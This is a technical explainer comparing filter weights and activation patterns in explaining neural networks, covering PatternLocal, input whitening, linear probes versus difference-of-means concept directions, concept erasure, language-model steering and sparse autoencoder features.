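Pattern methods can succeed on XOR, even though no single pixel is associated with the label, because the shapes never move. A dense network can solve XOR with one ReLU unit that is active when both shapes are bright and another that is active when both are dark. Each unit's output varies with the pixels of both shapes, so its pattern shows both. PatternNet estimates patterns from the outputs of hidden units, so it doesn't need a linear relation between the pixels and the label.

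The scoring also favours pattern methods when the shapes are fixed. In the linear version, Clark and colleagues count the locations of both shapes as important, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. They observe that PatternNet and PatternAttribution tend to show both shapes, which this scoring treats as correct. When the shapes move, only the one in the image counts, and it is also much smaller. Before their edges are slightly blurred, the two fixed shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels and a moving one covers 64. A map that spreads importance evenly would have a mass accuracy of 0.125 for the fixed shapes and 0.016 for a moving one. Part of the drop in scores for moving shapes could therefore come from the measure.

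### A separate pattern for each image

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to solve the problem by estimating a new pattern for each image from similar images. Their method, PatternLocal, works with any model and takes five steps:

1. Choose the image to explain. If it has too many pixels, describe it with fewer numbers, for example one for each superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels.
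2. Fit a local linear surrogate, a linear model that imitates the network near this image. LIME does this by blanking out random parts of the image, recording the network's output for each altered copy and finding the weights w that best predict those outputs.
3. Apply the surrogate to the training images, which gives each one an output ỹ = w·x.
4. Weight the training images by how close they are to the image being explained.
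5. Regress each input on ỹ, using these weights.

The result is

a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var[ỹ] + λ)

where the covariance and variance are weighted averages over nearby images. The constant λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate when there are few of them. Apart from the weighting and the penalty, this is the linear pattern again. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output and not the true label, because the label would explain the task and not the model.

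They illustrate the method with an XOR problem that has three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the third input contains only the distractor d. A model can recover the label from (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), because the distractor cancels in both brackets. Near any point, the best linear approximation of this product has weights proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

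At a point with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the weights are (2, 1, −1). LIME or a gradient would therefore give the suppressor x₃ as much importance as x₂. But when we apply these weights to the rest of the data, we get

ỹ = 2(s₁ + d) + (s₂ − d) − d = 2s₁ + s₂

The distractor has cancelled, so x₃ has zero covariance with ỹ. If s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, the covariances of the three inputs with ỹ are 2, 1 and 0, and the variance of ỹ is 5. Dividing the covariances by this variance gives the pattern (0.4, 0.2, 0).

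However, this proof uses covariances from the whole data set, whereas step 4 restricts the data to a neighbourhood. All points in a small neighbourhood have a similar value of x₁ = s₁ + d, so a high d there usually goes with a low s₁, and the distractor is no longer independent of the signals. The next table, which is an original calculation, shows the effect when d also has variance 1 and the weights follow a bell curve around the point.

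| Standard deviation of the bell curve | Entry for x₃, relative to the entry for x₁ |
| --- | --- |
| Very large | 0 |
| 2 | −0.08 |
| 1 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.32 |
| Very small | −0.50 |

The last row gives the ratio in the weights. In a very small neighbourhood, all inputs vary equally and almost independently, so the pattern is just the weights again. The neighbourhood size in PatternLocal is therefore a compromise between describing the model near one image and removing the suppressor. In a simulation of the three-input problem, Gjølbye and colleagues found that the average importance of x₃ was almost zero, which suggests that a wide enough neighbourhood is workable in this case.

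On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods on XOR and on moved and rotated shapes over white noise. Over a smoothed background, it did much better than the other explanation methods on moving shapes, but the Sobel and Laplace filters matched or beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' performance to the shapes' sharp edges. When they varied the mix of white and smoothed noise in the XOR images, PatternLocal stayed stable as the smoothed share rose, while the other methods got worse. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal removes suppressors, because the shapes and signal strength stayed the same.

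The comparison has two weaknesses. It leaves out PatternNet and PatternAttribution, so we don't know whether PatternLocal improves on them. Also, each method's settings were chosen by trying up to 200 combinations and keeping the one whose maps best matched the known answer on validation images. Someone explaining a real model can't tune this way because they don't have the right answer. PatternLocal also had more settings to adjust than any competitor, and several competitors had none.

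In the second test, a convolutional network had to classify the three to five artificial lesions in each brain scan as regular or irregular in shape. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of importance outside the lesions, so lower is better in every column.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, strongest parts | Share outside, strongest parts |
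| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Saliency map | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

On whole maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME. It had the shortest distance when Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the parts of each map with an importance above 0.9. Even then, Integrated Gradients placed a smaller share of its importance outside the lesions on average, though results varied widely between scans. The researchers reasonably argue that people look mainly at the strongest parts of a map, but these results don't support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

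PatternLocal also needs aligned data. Step 5 compares the same pixel across training images, so that pixel has to show roughly the same thing in each. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this to hold for medical scans taken from standard views and to fail for ordinary photographs. The method also needs enough training images that resemble the one being explained, and privacy rules may prevent access to them.

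### Whitening the inputs

If suppressors arise because inputs are correlated, one could whiten the inputs before training, which removes the correlations and gives every input the same variance. Clark and colleagues (2026) applied five such transformations to small tetromino images with smoothed backgrounds, trained new models on the transformed images and scored sixteen explanation methods.

Three closely related transformations, including sphering, brought the average scores almost back to the level for white noise, though the improvement varied considerably between explanation methods. The other two transformations helped less. One of them, partial regression, replaces each input with the part that the other inputs can't predict. Yet when Clark and colleagues worked out the best classifier for a problem with one informative input and one suppressor, only partial regression gave the suppressor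 a weight of zero.

The two-input data, with x₁ = y + e, x₂ = e and a distractor variance of 1, help explain this reversal. Sphering replaces the second input with approximately 1.77x₂ − 0.93x₁, which equals 0.84e − 0.93y. The new second input therefore contains signal, and the best filter is proportional to (1, −0.63). The heat map now correctly marks the second input, but a person would no longer recognise that input as the wall. In an image with many pixels, each whitened pixel may stay closer to its original, which could be why the method works better there.

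Partial regression replaces the first input with x₁ − x₂ = y, which is already the answer, so the model can use it alone. This method works because only one input contains signal. In an image, many neighbouring pixels contain the same signal, so removing the part of a pixel that its neighbours can predict also removes much of its signal.

Whitening may be worth trying before training a model. It is less useful for explaining an existing model, because the study measured explanations of new models trained on whitened data.

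### Should an explanation describe the data or the model?

Haufe co-authored both benchmarks, PatternLocal and the whitening study, which all use his criterion that an input is important only if it is statistically associated with the target. A rival view is that explanations should be faithful, meaning that they show which inputs the model uses. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that most heat map methods are designed to do this. The image degradation tests on VGG-16 are also based on faithfulness, since they measure how the output changes when pixels are altered.

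The two standards give different answers for the example in which x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and the model computes x₁ − x₂. The pattern entry for x₂ is zero, but raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, as much as lowering x₁ by 1 does.

Wilming and colleagues give several reasons to prefer association. People who see a highlighted brain region tend to assume it is related to the disease, or even causes it. A doctor who sees high importance for a feature they know is unrelated to the disease may wrongly conclude that the model can't be trusted. And since x₁ and x₂ vary together, changing one alone creates an input that the model would not normally receive.

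The last reason holds only if future inputs resemble past ones. If someone repaints the living room wall, x₂ changes but x₁ does not. If a clerk mistypes a patient's age, a model that uses age to correct blood pressure will give a different prediction, even though the pattern for age is zero. Someone looking for such weaknesses needs to know about x₂. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, but they consider analysing a model without its data insufficient.

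In the tetromino study, Clark and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is a poor criterion because it can assign high importance to suppressors. This is unlikely to persuade defenders of faithfulness, who would say that suppressors should get high importance because the model uses them.

A pattern can also mark an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose that two sensors measure the same temperature, so that x₁ = s and x₂ = s plus a tiny independent error, and that the model's filter is (1, 0). Both inputs rise with the output, so the pattern is (1, 1), yet unplugging the second sensor wouldn't change any prediction. An explanation that marks both sensors describes the data correctly, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which one the model depends on.

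The benchmarks can't count this as an error, because both inputs are associated with the target and a method may mark any such input. Wilming et al. and Clark et al. designed their scores to be lenient about omissions, since a model may use only some of the informative pixels. The scores don't penalize a method for marking informative pixels that the model ignores.

XOR poses a deeper problem for the association standard. Clark and colleagues state that the important pixels in their XOR version match the definition by Wilming and colleagues, but these pixels do not match it. Each shape is bright half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. A pixel is informative only in combination with one from the other shape. A suppressor is likewise uninformative about the target by itself and becomes informative once we know the other input. A rule that counts XOR pixels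 as important because they are informative in combination would therefore count suppressors as important too.

Separating the two cases requires knowing how the data were generated, which nobody knows for real data. Clark and colleagues use this knowledge when they allow an input to count as important because it is related to the target "by construction". Wilming and colleagues had considered a definition based on such underlying relations. They noted that a relation can cancel out and leave no statistical association, but thought this rather irrelevant in practice. The XOR benchmark contains this kind of cancellation.

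PatternAttribution falls between the two standards, because its product of weights and pattern is zero if either factor is zero.

| Case | Filter w | Pattern a | Product w ⊙ a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₂ is a suppressor | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ is an unused duplicate | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The product leaves out the suppressor because it isn't associated with the output, and the duplicate because the model doesn't use it. Wilming and colleagues make a similar recommendation, which is to keep only inputs that are associated with the target and also marked by a conventional method. For a single linear unit, the product is a sensible compromise. It shows which of the inputs that carry the signal the unit uses, which neither factor shows alone, but it still hides the effect that repainting the wall has on the output.

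The compromise is also less reliable than it appears in the table. PatternAttribution uses each input's association with the unit's own output, not with the target. Multiplying the imperfect filter discussed earlier, (1, −0.5), element by element with its pattern, (1.2, 0.4), gives (1.2, −0.2), so the suppressor gets a small negative share. The guarantee about unused inputs holds only within one layer, since PatternAttribution gave half of the score to the irrelevant x₂ in the two-layer network that computed x₁.

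## Can patterns replace probe weights for finding concepts in hidden layers?

The patterns so far belonged to single units or to a model's output, but researchers often look for a concept, such as "this photograph shows a band-aid" or "this statement is true", which may be spread over many units in a layer. To find it, they usually train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that uses one layer's activations to tell examples with the concept from examples without it. The probe outputs a score w·h, where w is the classifier's weights and h is the list of activations. A high score means that the concept is probably present.

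Many researchers then also use w as the direction that represents the concept inside the network. Researchers who work on image models call such a direction a "concept activation vector". Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, object that w is a filter, so it also depends on whatever the probe has to cancel.

### How a probe turns away from its concept

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations h as the sum of cv, where c is the strength of a concept and v is its direction, and a remainder from everything else. If c is independent of the remainder, the covariance of h with c is v times the variance of c, so the pattern is v. The best linear probe is then proportional to cov[h]⁻¹v, for the same reason that a unit's filter has this form.

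Fel and colleagues state that the two directions coincide only if the covariance is isotropic. This condition is right if the directions must coincide for every possible concept. For one concept, as for one filter, it is enough that multiplying v by the covariance matrix doesn't change its direction.

Suppose a layer has two units, and a concept raises the first activation by 4 and the second by 2. Within each group of examples, both activations also vary for other reasons, with a variance of 5 each and a covariance of 4. The pattern is (4, 2), which points along (2, 1). Multiplying it by the inverse of this covariance matrix gives the probe:

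(5 × 4 − 4 × 2, 5 × 2 − 4 × 4) / 9 = (4/3, −2/3)

The probe's weight vector points along (2, −1). (Using the covariance over all examples gives the same direction, because that covariance differs only by a term along the pattern.) The probe therefore gives the second unit a negative weight, even though that unit's activation rises with the concept. Interpreting the weights as the concept's direction would give the wrong sign for the concept's effect on that unit.

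### The difference of means is a pattern

For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is very easy to compute. Let t be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others, let p be the share with the concept, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two groups' average activations. Then

cov[h, t] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The variance of t is p(1 − p), so dividing by it leaves μ₁ − μ₀, the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues prove the same result.

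This pattern uses the true labels, whereas a hidden unit's pattern has to use the unit's own output. The two versions agree for the best linear probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that multiplying this probe by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the difference of means, up to scale.

Like any pattern, the difference of means also includes whatever tends to occur with the concept, such as paler skin in the photographs with band-aids. Fel and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating the direction for "water background" from 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water.

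### Detecting, adding and removing

Which direction is better depends on the task. The next table compares the two directions in the example, assuming the activations are normally distributed within each group. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

| | Probe (2, −1) | Pattern (2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the groups' average scores | 6 | 10 |
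| Standard deviation of the score within a group | 3 | 6.4 |
| AUROC when used as a detector | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Difference of means after removing the direction | (1.6, 3.2) | (0, 0) |
| AUROC of a new probe after the removal | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The probe detects the concept better than the pattern does, even though the groups lie further apart along the pattern. This is because factors other than the concept cause much less variation in the activations along the probe's direction, (2, −1).

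To remove a concept, one subtracts each example's component along a chosen direction. Fel and colleagues prove that this removes all linearly readable information only if the direction is the pattern. Removing the probe's direction disables that probe, but a new probe can still find the concept. The erasure method LEACE uses both directions. It uses the probe to estimate how much of the concept an example contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern.

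Even complete linear erasure can leave information that a nonlinear probe can detect. When Fel and colleagues trained the image model DINOv2 with LEACE applied at one of its middle layers, a newly fitted linear probe detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98.

A related task is to keep a concept in the activations but stop the model from using it. If the concept moves the activations by (4, 2), it leaves a later linear unit's output unchanged only if the unit's weights are orthogonal to (4, 2), such as (1, −2). If the weights are instead orthogonal to the probe, such as (1, 2), the output rises by 8 whenever the concept appears.

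The better direction for adding a concept, usually called steering, is less clear. Adding the pattern (4, 2) changes the activations as the concept does on average. Adding 1.2 times the probe's weights, 1.2 × (2, −1) = (2.4, −1.2), raises the probe's score by the same 6, but lowers the second activation, which the concept would raise. But steering aims to change the model's behaviour, which depends on later layers. A later unit with the weights (2, −1) would respond more if the activations moved along those weights than if they moved the same distance along the pattern. Researchers therefore can't tell from the theory which direction steers better and have to measure it.

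### Concept directions in image classifiers

Pahde and colleagues compared a pattern, the difference of means, with the weights of four kinds of linear probe. They used images to which they could add a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. For each image, they defined the true concept direction as the activations with the concept minus the activations without it. In VGG-16, the pattern was closer to these directions than the probe weights at every convolutional layer on all three data sets, but the probe was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

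This result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. An average of such paired differences is itself a difference of means, so the definition of the true direction favours the pattern.

Pahde and colleagues' tests of how well the directions work in practice are more informative. One used drawings of birds from ten classes. A single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each class and all other parts were random, so a trained network has to rely on the defining part. They multiplied the gradient of the class score by the concept direction and calculated the share of results that were positive. A share of one half means that the network appears insensitive to the concept. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the share was as far from one half as possible with patterns, as it should be, but not with probe weights. In ResNet-18, every method got a perfect score, possibly because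 the concepts there were spread over the whole image.

They also tried to make networks stop relying on misleading features. They first trained networks to associate a timestamp with melanoma, or a brighter X-ray with a certain age group, then trained them further with a penalty on the gradient along the estimated concept direction. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the misleading feature. "Best probe" is the highest score among the four classifiers.

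| Network and shortcut | No penalty | Best probe | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The pattern did better in five of the six cases, with margins far larger than the standard errors of about 0.01 reported for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. But it sometimes lowered accuracy on images without the misleading feature. The largest losses were in ResNet-18 with the timestamp, where accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 while the probes kept it at 0.82 or above, and in EfficientNet-B0 with brightness, where it fell from 0.79 to 0.74 while the probes kept it at 0.79. In VGG-16 with brightness, however, the pattern left accuracy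 at 0.78, while the probes lowered it to between 0.69 and 0.77. For real band-aids in the skin photographs, the pattern's advantage in accuracy disappeared in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, which had hardly relied on the band-aids to begin with.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the probe for tasks that depend on detection. Their example is a model that scores an image for a list of concepts and then classifies it from those scores.

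Fel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a newer network. Their classifier had to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, but in training every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. They penalised its reliance on the background and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. To choose the penalised direction, they maximised

(squared correlation with the concept) × (variance along the direction)^γ

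Setting γ = 0 gives the best linear probe, γ = 1 gives the difference of means, and a very large γ gives the direction in which the activations vary most. At γ = 0, worst-group accuracy was about 61% with a linear classifier on top of DINOv2 and 63% with a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, stayed level between 1 and 2, and then fell. In the main experiments with the difference of means, it was above 94% for both classifiers.

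The comparison at γ = 0 makes ordinary probes look weaker than they are, because a standard logistic probe did better. The flat stretch also means that the difference of means did not stand out in this experiment. Fel and colleagues prefer it partly for its simple formula.

### Steering language models

Sadeghi and Becker asked the same question about three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: LLaMA-3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. They also moved gradually from probe to pattern, using the directions

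(cov_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where cov_W is the covariance within the groups and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ gives a probe and a very large one gives the difference of means. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per activation. In the two-unit example τ is 5, and the direction turns from (2, −1) at λ = 0 to (8, 1) at λ = τ and finally to (2, 1).

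The truthfulness data were true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. Steering consisted of adding a direction to the activations. All directions were compared at the same size of side effect, defined as the change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. Without this control, a direction could appear more effective simply because it disturbed the model more.

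The best detectors lay near λ = τ and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better. But Sadeghi and Becker had estimated the directions from longer pieces of each review than the ones they steered. When they repeated the experiment with matching texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ, divided by that of the difference of means.

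| Concept and model | Original texts | Matching texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matching texts, the difference of means steered clearly more strongly than the probe in five of the six cases. The exception was truthfulness in Gemma, where the effect of the difference of means fell to about a third of its size once Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt. In all six cases, with either set of texts, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best detectors did.

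To explain this, Sadeghi and Becker tested the assumption that a push changes behaviour only through its component along the difference of means. That assumption predicted where steering worked best in all six cases, but not always how well it worked. For truthfulness in Gemma at λ = τ, the predicted relative effect was 0.33 and the measured one was 0.64, so other components of the push must matter too.

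The effects are changes in the relative probabilities of answers or words, which can shift without changing the model's answer. The truthfulness directions also came from the data set that Sadeghi and Becker used for testing, although from different questions.

Patterns and probe weights also change differently when activations are rescaled. If every value of one activation doubles, its entry in the pattern doubles, but its probe weight has to halve to give the same score. This matters when transferring a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps in both directions between two models' activations on neutral text. To transfer directions from the first model to the second, they applied the forward map to the difference of means and the transpose of the reverse map to the probe.

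The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The carried differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the second model's own differences of means. These percentages measure different things, and part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text.

### Encoders as filters, decoders as patterns

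Probes and differences of means both need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels, by learning to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the basic form:

f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc), rebuilt h = W_dec f + b

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc computes how active one feature is. The matching column of the decoder matrix W_dec is what that feature adds to the rebuilt activations.

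Fel and colleagues interpret the encoder row as a filter and the decoder column as a pattern. They recommend the row for detecting a concept and the column for specifying one, for example in a penalty. They state this in a short passage and don't test it.

Reading the decoder as a set of patterns has a mathematical basis. If we hold the feature activities f fixed, we can find the decoder that minimises the squared reconstruction error by regressing h on f. The solution is cov[h, f] cov[f]⁻¹, which is Haufe and colleagues' formula for the joint patterns of several outputs. In practice the match is only approximate, because training may stop short of the minimum or restrict the columns. For instance, the training procedure in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rescales every column to length 1 before each step.

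The comparison is looser for the encoder. Its rows don't come from multiplying patterns by an inverse covariance matrix, since training also has to keep most features inactive. There are usually far more features than activations, so a row can't be orthogonal to all the other features' columns. The ReLU and the bias have to suppress the contributions from other features that the row can't cancel.

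As evidence that rows and columns separate in trained autoencoders, Fel and colleagues cite earlier work on feature absorption, in which the encoder row turns away from features that occur together with its own while the decoder column doesn't. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer's activations are (0, 0) for a text without animals, (1, 0) for one about a cat and (1, 1) for one about a dog. Two features can rebuild all three texts, with at most one feature active at a time:

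| Feature | Encoder row | Decoder column | Active for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Animal" | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | cats |
| "Dog" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | dogs |

The "animal" feature has the same filter and pattern as the unit in the original two-input data. Its decoder column is the direction in which activations change when a text mentions an animal, as Fel and colleagues would expect. But its encoder row is a poor animal detector because it misses every dog. A probe trained on labelled texts could use the weights (1, 0) and find dogs as well as other animals. The row detects the feature the autoencoder learned, which may be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. The "dog" column has a similar problem, because adding it to the activations also adds "animal".
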